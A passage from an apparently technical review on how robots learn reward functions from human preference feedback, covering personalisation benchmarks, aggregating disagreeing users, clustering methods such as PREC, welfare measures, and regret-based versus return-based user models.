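Li and colleagues tested six existing policies without training them on preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.6 percent of tasks when the instruction included no preference. The next table shows its results when the instruction did include one, before and after fine-tuning on examples. Satisfaction is the average of a four-level grade (0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1), and a failed task counts as 0.

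| Preference type | Tasks completed before | Satisfaction before | Tasks completed after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the policy usually completed the tasks with motion and skill preferences but ignored the preferences. Its satisfaction scores match a grade of 0.25 for every completed task. After fine-tuning, it followed most preferences when it completed the task, but it failed more of the tasks that involved a particular skill than before.

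The gains depended heavily on familiar scenes. When the researchers kept the task and the preference but changed the layout, average satisfaction across all preferences fell from 82 to 28 percent. Examples from more layouts helped more than additional examples from the same ones. A robot that had learned to avoid the laptop on one desk might therefore fail on another, while a robot with a weight on distance from the laptop would only need to locate the laptop on the new desk.

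Fine-tuning can also make the policy worse at tasks it could already do. When Li and colleagues trained it first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, it completed 52 percent of tasks that involved no preference. Mixing the two kinds of examples raised this to 91 percent, but satisfaction with motion preferences was 66 percent, compared with 85 percent after training on preferences alone. Mixed training also helped with indirect requests, such as when a user says that a mug has just come out of the microwave and expects the robot to infer that it should use the handle. Satisfaction on these requests was 70 percent with mixed training and 43 percent without it.

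Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the policy satisfied both in only 25 percent of attempts. In the reverse test, the researchers trained the policy on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked for the second alone. The policy completed 37.5 percent of the tasks but never satisfied the second preference. It had apparently learned the pair as if "slowly and by the handle" were one style. A robot with separate weights or scores for each quality can change one without changing the others, provided that the features describe what the user wants.

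The benchmark covers only preferences that someone can put into words and a computer can check. Fifteen people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but no user taught the robot a preference of their own.

### When a style changes the goal

The boundary between goal and style depends partly on how someone words the task. LIBERO-PeRM requires that a robot be able to satisfy every preference without changing the goal. But 15 of its 37 preferences are user profiles, which can change what the robot picks up or where it puts things, so LIBERO-PeRM words the task generally enough that either choice counts as success. Similarly, choosing coffee over tea is a matter of style if the instruction is "bring a drink", but part of the goal if it is "bring a coffee".

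Some requests, such as "assist the student", don't specify a task. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that interprets these requests. It learns which kinds of task a person prefers to hand over by comparing the tasks they do themselves with those they ask the robot to do. This is also a personal preference, but it concerns what the robot should do rather than how it should do it.

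A robot could distinguish a style preference from a task requirement by finding out whether the user would accept the result without the quality in question. The careful user prefers the detour but would still drink coffee that had passed over the laptop. Another user might consider any path over the laptop a failure, so that user's success bonus should require that the mug arrive full and never cross the laptop. Both users would choose the detour in a comparison, but the second could rate the straight path as unacceptable.

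Designs that treat every quality as a number can blur the distinction between a task's goal and the user's preferred style. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, the robot puts a cube in one of three bowls, and the user chooses the bowl by setting a target score, as they do for speed or smoothness. This lets one policy serve several goals, but its input doesn't mark the bowl as essential and speed as optional. A style can also defeat the goal in some contexts. For example, LIBERO-PeRM includes a preference for throwing an object instead of placing it, which would spill a full mug.

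Li and colleagues tested what happens when a preference is incompatible with the task. The fine-tuned policy completed the task but violated the preference in 33 percent of attempts, satisfied the preference but failed the task in 29 percent, and did neither in 38 percent. The benchmark gives priority to the task, but a user might not. Someone who has told the robot never to carry coffee over the laptop may prefer to go without coffee if the only path crosses the laptop.

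## What should a robot do when its users want different things?

The company that makes a mug-carrying arm may collect answers from hundreds of people before the arm reaches its eventual user. Adapting to one known user is easier because every answer comes from the same person. When many people answer, hurried and careful users contradict each other, and a robot that fits one reward function to all their answers treats the disagreement as random error.

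### What happens when a robot pools everyone's answers

Suppose the arm also puts the mug away, on either a left or a right shelf. Half of the users always choose left and half always choose right. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best when

return of left − return of right = ln(share choosing left / share choosing right)

If users split evenly, the difference is zero, so the robot is indifferent between the shelves even though every user has a firm preference. If 70 percent choose left, the difference is 0.85. A robot that maximises return then uses the left shelf in every home, and 30 percent of users always get the wrong one. Collecting more answers only makes the estimate of the difference more precise.

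*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of failure in simulation. When users wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze, the pooled reward averaged their preferences and the agent went to the wrong place. When most users wanted a household robot to leave a bowl on the desk, the pooled reward favoured the desk for everyone.

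With more than two options, the robot may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to be compared.

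Suppose 60 percent of users rank three shelves, from best to worst, as left, right, middle, and 40 percent rank them right, middle, left. The left shelf's count is 0.6. The right shelf's is 0.7, the average of the 40 percent who prefer it to the left shelf and the 100 percent who prefer it to the middle one. The robot therefore uses the right shelf, although most people prefer the left. If the majority pretended to like the right shelf least, that shelf's count would fall to 0.4 and the robot would use the left one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

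Pooling can also hide how strongly people prefer one path. Suppose 55 percent of users are hurried, 45 percent are careful, and nobody makes mistakes. The straight path wins most comparisons, but its return is 0.28 higher than the detour's for a hurried user and 0.38 lower for a careful one, so the detour has the higher average return (0.59 against 0.57). This calculation assumes that returns mean the same thing for different people, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

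A more flexible reward model does not solve the problem unless it distinguishes between users. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blends four reward networks in proportions that depend on the motion. Trained on labels from crowds of annotators, it did better on average than single-network methods on walking, maze and manipulation tasks. But the blend does not depend on the user, so an evenly split crowd would still leave the robot indifferent between the shelves.

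### A mixture of reward functions

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, assume that the answers come from several reward functions. In their main example, a Fetch robot puts a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot might knock something off. The top shelf has some room but is for cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of room but is for toys. The robot does not know who gave each ranking, so it learns the weights of each reward function together with the share of answers that each one produces:

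P(ranking) = sum over reward functions of (share of answers × P(ranking | reward function))

The last factor comes from the Plackett-Luce model. Sorting the answers by person would not always separate the reward functions, because one person can have several. Myers and colleagues give the example of a timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

The method uses rankings because anonymous comparisons can hide the groups. Suppose half of the users rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse. The users then split evenly on every pair of shelves. The same happens if half rank them middle, top, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse. The robot cannot distinguish these two populations using single comparisons, however many it collects. It can distinguish them using rankings, because nobody in the second population would rank the shelves top,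 middle, bottom.

Longer rankings can separate more reward functions. In theory, given unlimited answers that follow the model, rankings of six motions are enough to identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight motions are enough to identify six. In a simulation with 100 pairs of users, the error of a mixture of two reward functions fell over 15 rankings, while the median error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant.

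Myers and colleagues also had 26 people, grouped in pairs, rank videos of the real robot. The mixture predicted later rankings somewhat better than a simple single-reward method, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant in a second study, in which each of 24 people judged a simulated spacecraft by one of two instructions that the learning algorithm never received. The single-reward method was a weak comparison because it used only the top-ranked motion from each answer.

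The designer has to choose the number of reward functions beforehand, but guessing too high may do little harm. In a simulation with five true reward functions, assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five, and the only assumption that did significantly worse was that there was just one.

A mixture describes the whole group of users, so the robot still has to infer which reward function a new user has. Suppose 70 percent of users are hurried and 30 percent are careful. A new user chooses a motion with a clearance of 3 and a speed of 1 over one with a clearance of 1 and a speed of 3. Careful users make this choice 77 percent of the time and hurried users 23 percent, so the probability that the new user is careful rises from 30 to 59 percent. A second such answer raises it to 83 percent.

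### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, represents what each user wants with a hidden variable, which is a list of numbers, rather than with a fixed set of reward functions. An encoder network estimates these numbers from a few of the user's comparisons. The reward model and the policy both take the numbers as an extra input, so the robot can adapt to a new user without retraining. Hwang and colleagues' policy similarly took reward weights as an input, but variational preference learning doesn't require anyone to define the objectives.

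Training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log P(user's answers | hidden variable) + penalty × (distance between the encoder's estimate and a common prior)

The estimate is a probability distribution, and the second term penalizes large departures from the prior that the data don't support. The training data must show which answers came from the same person, but they need not identify that person.

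Comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards, so one user's rewards can come out far larger than another's, which makes it harder to train one policy for both. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

In simulated navigation and object-moving tasks, the method served individual simulated users better than pooling did. It also worked with 100 simulated users who ranked five places for a bowl. Choosing the questions by information gain achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

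The encoder can also fail to learn anything about users. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it sometimes gives every user the same estimate, which reduces the method to a single pooled reward. This can happen when each user gives few answers and the reward model can predict most of them without the hidden variable. On language data with four kinds of user, the encoder failed this way at every penalty they tried. With the larger of their two language models, accuracy was 57 percent, the same as with pooling.

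The remedy is to invent an opposite for each user by reversing all the user's choices, then train the encoder to give the real and invented users mirror-image estimates. Accuracy rose to 62 percent.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed the same collapse in simulated control tasks. Their alternative does not require knowing which answers came from the same person. It represents each trajectory as a vector, subtracts the rejected vector from the preferred one in every comparison, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers determine how much weight each direction gets, and the robot trains a policy for the resulting reward. The new user can answer any number of questions, whereas the hidden-variable method requires a fixed number.

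### Grouping users with PREC

A robot maker may prefer a few well-tested policies to endless personal variations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, designed Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC) for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. **Learn a shared encoder.** The method pools everyone's recorded motions without their labels. A network learns to compress each state and action into 128 numbers by predicting how the state will change next. Labelling mistakes cannot affect this step.
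2. **Collect labels.** Each user marks a different small sample of short clips as good or bad.
3. **Create the clusters.** The designer chooses their number, and each gets a reward model that uses the fixed encoder. The probability of a "good" label is 1 / (1 + exp(−average reward per step)).
4. **Assign the users.** For each cluster, the method multiplies together the probabilities that its reward model gives to a user's labels, then multiplies by a fixed prior. The user joins the cluster with the highest result.
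5. **Update the reward models.** Each user's labels count fully in their own cluster and at 5 percent of that weight in every other cluster. Kim and colleagues call this a leaky update.
6. **Repeat and train.** After eight rounds of steps 4 and 5, the method trains one policy for each cluster.

Suppose a user labels the detour good and the straight path bad. One cluster's model gives these labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for a product of 0.56. The other cluster's model gives them 0.4 and 0.1, for a product of 0.04. With equal priors, the probability that the user belongs to the first cluster is 93 percent.

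The leak stops a small cluster's model from fitting the quirks of one or two people, but it also pulls a small minority's reward towards everyone else's. With 30 users, the model for a cluster of two also learns from the 28 people outside it, who together count as much as 1.4 members.

Kim and colleagues tested the grouping with 30 simulated users, who each gave 50 labels for each of four simulated walking robots. The table shows silhouette scores, which range from −1 to 1. Scores are higher when users' true weights are closer to those of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster.

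| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Learn a model for each user, then group them | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the true features, then group them | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's lead grew with the number of user groups, even over a method that had the true features. The other methods must estimate each person's preferences from 50 labels before grouping anyone, while PREC improves the groups and the reward models together.

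### Three ways to measure welfare

To judge whether the resulting policies serve people well, Kim and colleagues score each user's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and combine the scores in three ways:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average. Small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few.
- Egalitarian welfare is the average among the worst-off 30 percent, so gains for anyone else do not count.
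- Nash welfare is the geometric mean. Doubling a low score helps as much as doubling a high one, so it rewards both high and evenly spread satisfaction.

For example, here is how seven hurried users and three careful ones would fare with the mug. The middle path has a speed of 0.65 and a clearance of 0.5.

| Policy | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path for everyone | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
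| Middle path for everyone | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Detour for everyone | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Each group's preferred path | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Giving each group its own path is best on every measure. If the ten people have to share one policy, the straight path is best on utilitarian welfare and, narrowly, on Nash welfare, but the middle path is best for the worst-off.

Kim and colleagues compared PREC with a single shared policy and with a separate policy for each user. The 30 simulated users gave 50 labels each for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five clusters had the highest welfare on all four robots and all three measures. This result largely held when simulated mistakes altered 16 or 28 percent of the labels.

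Some users still did badly. Averaged over versions with two, three and five clusters, PREC's utilitarian welfare ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across robots, and its egalitarian welfare ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. The leak generally helped the worst-off users, raising egalitarian welfare from 0.36 to 0.48 on one robot.

### Fit, data and validation

The best design depends on how much feedback each user will give. On one robot, a one-legged hopper, PREC generally did much better than both alternatives with 10 to 50 labels per user, although the shared policy served the worst-off users about as well or better when labels were scarce. With 500 labels per user, separate policies had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. This is consistent with how pooling works, since ten similar users who give 50 labels each also provide 500 labels for their shared reward model.

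Checking separate policies also takes a lot of work. The United States requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons intended for medical use. A maker with 30 users might have to validate 30 policies, but only three if it grouped the users into three clusters that each shared a policy.

| Design | Fit to the user | Feedback from each user | What the maker has to validate |
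|---|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | Good for people who agree with the crowd | Little | One policy |
| PREC | As good as the nearest cluster | Little | One policy per cluster |
| Hidden variable | Potentially individual | A few answers, after training on a crowd | One policy, for every value of the hidden variable |
| Separate policies | Individual | A lot | One policy per user |

Adding clusters improves the fit only while each cluster has enough data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a test with a language model and film ratings. Accuracy rose from 73 percent with one cluster to 76 percent with 25, then fell to 74 percent with 50. The disparity between clusters fell from 0.10 with one cluster to 0.07 with 20, then rose to 0.27 with 50.

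PREC has not yet been tested with real people or physical robots. There is some evidence that real annotators form useful groups. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) improved reward models for text summaries by clustering the people who had judged the summaries.

### Users who fit no cluster, and users who change

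PREC assigns every user to a cluster, even if none fits. Suppose there are two clusters. The first cluster's model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second's gives each a probability of 0.45. After 50 labels, PREC calculates a probability of over 99 percent that the user belongs to the first cluster, because it only compares the clusters with each other. A robot could detect a poor fit by checking whether the chosen model predicts the user's new labels better than chance. If it doesn't, the robot could ask for more feedback and learn a separate reward.

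Welfare scores can also hide such people. If three of 30 users have a satisfaction of 0.1 and the next six worst-off have 0.7, egalitarian welfare is still a fairly good 0.5.

The hidden-variable method may have similar trouble with someone unlike anyone in its training data. Kalra and colleagues' method can combine its directions in new proportions, and in simulation it adapted to users whose preferences lay outside the original crowd's range. But it cannot represent a preference its directions do not capture, such as a dislike of noise if the trajectory vectors contain no information about sound.

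PREC can be slow to adapt when a user's preferences change, because it treats all of their labels as evidence about one fixed cluster. If someone gives 50 labels while in a hurry and later becomes careful, they may need to give about 50 more before PREC moves them to another cluster. Giving less weight to old labels would speed this up, and the move itself would take little extra work because the maker has already validated the other cluster's policy. With a hidden variable, the robot can make a new estimate from a few recent answers. Neither approach alone lets the robot detect that a usually careful user is late this morning.

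## What else shapes a person's answers besides what they want?

In the noisy-rational model, only the returns of the options and random error influence an answer. If a user picks the clip in which the mug passes over the laptop, a robot with this model can conclude only that the user cares little about clearance or made a mistake. But the user may have been judging how sensibly the robot acted, or may not have seen where the motion was leading. Answers also depend on which features the user is watching, how the robot behaved earlier and how much the user's standards have drifted.

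### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Most methods that learn from short clips assume that people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall regret:

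regret = sum over the steps of (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

Here V*(s) is the best return the robot can still achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it can achieve after taking action a there. A clip made up entirely of the best decisions has a regret of zero. If every action has a predictable result, the sum simplifies to

regret = V*(start of the clip) − (return within the clip + V*(end of the clip))

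With β = 1, the two user models for a choice between clips A and B are

return model: P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return of A − return of B)))

regret model: P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

Suppose the user wants the coffee soon, so every step before delivery has a reward of −1, and the mug starts five steps away. Each of these clips shows two steps:

| Clip | Return within the clip | Best return afterwards | Regret |
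|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the user | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Towards the user, brushing some papers (costs 1 extra) | −3 | −3 | 1 |

The return model predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer the clip moving towards them or the one moving away, because both take two steps. The regret model predicts a 98 percent chance that they prefer the clip moving towards them. When the choice is between moving away and brushing the papers, the return model gives moving away a 73 percent chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives brushing the papers a 95 percent chance.

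The models agree when both motions start in the same state and continue to the end of the task with predictable results. A robot therefore avoids the problem by showing whole deliveries, such as the straight path and the detour, but not by showing clips of one or two seconds, as Christiano and colleagues' system did. The models also differ when luck is involved. If the arm throws the mug and it happens to land upright in front of the user, the return is high, but throwing it was still a bad decision.

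Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online. Participants learned how a delivery van earns and loses money on a grid, such as gaining $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short routes. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57 percent, and the return model roughly 54 percent. The regret model described the answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

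The choice of model mattered more when the robot had few answers to learn from. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the return model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision. If a user doesn't know that the arm's elbow would hit a lamp on the short route, they may mark the robot down for a sensible detour. The model also takes more computation, because V* and Q* change with every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid solving the task again for each one.

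### Mistaking regret for reward

Many robots use the return model anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a robot learns if people's answers reflect regret. The robot learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the mug example, every step has a true reward of −1, but the robot learns 0 for a step towards the user and −2 for a step away.

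If the robot learns these numbers exactly, the same policies remain optimal despite the mistake, and the robot can find them faster because each number already accounts for later consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods based on the return model work so well even though the model describes people poorly.

Small errors in the robot's estimates can make it behave wrongly, though. Comparisons between clips of equal length show only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every step's reward changes none of the model's predictions. In the mug example, waiting in place has an advantage of −1. If the robot's estimates are all 1.5 too high, waiting earns 0.5 per step, and the robot can collect more by waiting forever than by delivering the mug. If every loop back to an earlier state loses reward instead, the robot will try to finish even a task that it should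 continue.

The study compared using the learned numbers as a reward with taking the action that has the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding examples of what happens after the task ends, when the reward is always zero, reduced the errors but did not remove them.

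The mistake also makes it harder to tell what the user wants. If a robot has learned a reward of −2 for stepping away, the user seems to dislike backward motion, although this user only wants the coffee soon. If someone then puts a box in the way and the arm has to back up, the learned rewards will penalise it for doing what the user would want.

### Changing the person's answers to fit the model

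Instead of looking for a better user model, researchers can try to make people's answers fit the existing one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery van:

- They displayed each route's return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. In a follow-up, participants learned the rule with the van and then applied it to a spaceship task with different rewards.
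- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The return version asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret version asked which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's answers matched what an error-free follower of each rule would choose. Each control group answered without the intervention.

| Intervention | Return rule: control | Return rule: after | Regret rule: control | Regret rule: after |
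|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All four changes for the return rule were statistically significant. For the regret rule, the only significant changes came from displaying the number and training on the same task. The control groups already followed regret more closely than return, which left less room for improvement. In the new task, participants trained on regret also found it harder to concentrate than those trained on return, and the researchers suspect the regret group was tired. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10.

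A robot could not display these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function it is trying to learn. Changing the question is easy, but the effect on people's answers can be hard to predict. In a version of the task with random teleportation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the van ended up. Instead, the question moved their answers significantly towards the regret rule, which ignores luck.

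Answers that fit a model better are not necessarily better evidence of what people want. Training people on the return rule made their answers fit it much better, yet the robot learned good behaviour less reliably from those answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of determining the reward with the return model. Training people on regret before the new task did not improve the fit, but it did improve the learned reward.

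Training can also replace people's own judgment with a calculation. When people rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the return rule scored 4.2 and the regret rule 6.3. Explaining how to answer seems reasonable when people agree with the explanation, as most did for regret, but when they disagree, the robot learns how well they can follow instructions. The study could not test whether training distorts personal preferences, because the researchers had told everyone what the van should achieve.

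### Assuming the wrong β

Even when people do judge motions by their returns, the robot has to assume how reliably they do so. In the earlier example with equally likely careful, balanced and hurried users, one answer for the careful option raised the robot's belief in "careful" to 0.51 with β = 1. With β = 3, it would rise to 0.65. Here is what the robot would believe after ten such questions:

| Actual user | Answers for the careful option | Belief in "careful", assuming β = 1 | Belief in "careful", assuming β = 3 |
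|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, β = 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Careful, β = 3 | 10 of 10 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

The numbers of answers are typical of each user. When the robot overestimates the first user's reliability, it concludes from the two mistakes that the user is probably balanced. Underestimating the second user's reliability does almost no harm.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks. They also proved that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best fits whatever β the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise assuming a low β when there is no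 good estimate of it.

A short calibration session can estimate β, the reliability of a person's answers. The robot tells the person which reward function to pursue, asks for feedback and finds the β that best explains it. Because the robot knows the returns, it can separate unreliable answers from mild preferences. In the simulations, calibration used five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. The robot then learned new rewards about as well as if it had known the true β. With very unreliable users, the estimated β worked much better than the common default of β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues report that fitting β also helped in a study with real people. However, someone pretending to care only about speed may be more or less consistent than when choosing for themselves.

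The robot should estimate β separately for each signal, because guiding an arm with a joystick is usually harder than choosing between two videos. Reliability also affects which signal is most useful. In the simulations, even when both signals had the same β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β. It is therefore not always best to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as Palan and colleagues did.

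### Errors that don't average out

A lower β makes the robot more cautious about mistakes, but it still treats them as random, and some are systematic. For example, a person who plans only a few moves ahead may repeatedly steer the mug into a gap that leads over the laptop. More demonstrations like this would make the robot more confident that the person doesn't mind the mug passing over the laptop.

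Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour in randomly generated tasks and a driving task. Wrongly modelling the person as noisily rational harmed the robot's reward estimates far more than the irrationality did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that models them as seeing both infers that the larger reward is not worth much more to them. If the robot has a correct model of the person's irrationality, their behaviour can reveal more about what they want than perfectly rational behaviour would.

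No user model is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the distortion can be severe in the worst case. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived because this person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, the person is up to a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in one narrow range, but only if they have a particular kind of reward function.

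Under a more natural condition, the reward error stays in proportion to the model error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's predictions in the situations the person encounters. Halving it halves the upper limit on the error. The constant c is larger when action probabilities depend more sharply on the weights. The condition is roughly that once increasing a weight makes an action less likely, increasing it further never makes that action more likely. This often holds, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it doesn't.

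They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed skilled piloting could easily misjudge where they were heading. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of user models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

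This result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' more worrying one. A model that ignores short-sightedness can be far from the truth, and because the limit is proportional to the model's error, it then allows a large mistake. The limit also applies to the weights, not to the robot's behaviour, and in some environments a small error in the weights can lead to a very bad decision.

### People who act and people who teach

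Someone who knows that the robot is learning may choose an example because it is informative, even if they would prefer a different motion. The dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments similarly used praise to communicate what to do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a literal listener, who uses only the plain meaning of a message, from a pragmatic listener, who also considers why the speaker chose it. If someone says they ate some of the cookies, a pragmatic listener infers that they did not eat them all.

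Sumers and colleagues modelled an expert who helps a learner choose mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick, or a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. In simulation, instructions worked better when the learner would make only one choice, and descriptions worked better when it would make many choices alone. The right interpretation therefore depends on how far ahead the speaker is thinking. A user who tells the mug robot to go left may have only today's table in mind. The researchers' pragmatic listener can estimate both how far ahead the speaker is thinking and the speaker's reward function, which makes it less vulnerable to a wrong assumption. In an online experiment, pragmatic listening recovered people's reward functions.

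Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching can make a robot confidently wrong. Suppose a user can demonstrate a detour (clearance 3, speed 1), a compromise (clearance 2, speed 2) or a direct path (clearance 1, speed 3). A perfect teacher would show the detour if careful, the compromise if balanced and the direct path if hurried. A robot that expects such a teacher and sees the compromise becomes certain that the user is balanced. But a careful user who is just moving the mug, with β = 1, would take the compromise 30 percent of the time. A robot that expected ordinary behaviour and saw the compromise would put the chance that the user is balanced at only 36 percent, barely above its starting estimate. If the user was teaching, this robot learns more slowly than it could, but it can still correct itself with further demonstrations.

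### The shortage of tests on people

Simulated users rarely reveal these problems because researchers have to program them with a user model, often the same one the robot assumes. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues also compared regret and return in 100 simulated delivery tasks, where each model learned from answers it had generated itself. The regret model did better with every amount of data. This shows that regret-based answers would be more informative if people gave them, but only the human data could show whether people do. The simulated tests of MAVRL and PREC also don't show whether people answer the way those methods assume.

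When people do take part, they are often close to the research. The TurtleBot and backflip trainers were researchers on those projects. Hong and colleagues recruited Lunar Lander players from their laboratory and the wider AI research group at Berkeley. Such participants may know how an algorithm will use their answers, which makes them more likely to give answers that suit the algorithm.

Recruiting ordinary users solves only part of the problem. To check an inferred reward function, researchers need to know the true one, so they often tell participants what to want, as in both studies with the delivery van. If participants use their own preferences, researchers usually have to check the robot's estimate against further answers from the same people, who may repeat the same systematic errors.

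## Why can a reward fit the answers and still miss the intent?

Even if the robot has the right user model and the user answers every question honestly and accurately, the robot can learn a reward function that agrees with every answer but produces motions the user dislikes. This can happen when several reward functions fit the answers equally well, or when the robot has no feature for what the user cares about. A reward model can also rely on something that is only correlated with good behaviour, and a bad motion can look good to the person judging it.

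### Rewards that no answer can separate

Suppose the laptop and the person are side by side, so moving the mug away from one always moves it equally far from the other. The robot now treats the two distances as separate features instead of using the smaller one as clearance. The table compares three users who all put a weight of 0.2 on speed and divide the remaining 0.8 differently between the two distances. In the last two columns, the person has moved to the other side of the table, near the detour. The straight path is then 0.2 from the laptop and 0.6 from the person, and the detour is 0.8 from the laptop and 0.1 from the person.

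| What the user wants to avoid | Straight path, side by side | Detour, side by side | Straight path, person moved | Detour, person moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Only the person | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Both equally | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

While the laptop and the person are side by side, the user's answers depend only on the sum of the two distance weights. The robot therefore cannot distinguish between users who divide that sum differently, however many questions it asks. If it assumes an even split, it will take the straight path once the person moves, which is wrong for a user who cares only about the laptop.

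The robot can tell the two features apart if the scene changes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while the user rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the user moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the edit.

The researchers tested this in a scene where a cup stood next to a laptop and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When they corrected the robot's motion, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right feature, but two others also kept the robot away from safe places. The successful model relied on hand-built descriptions of where each object was relative to the gripper. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think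 to move the laptop instead of the arm.

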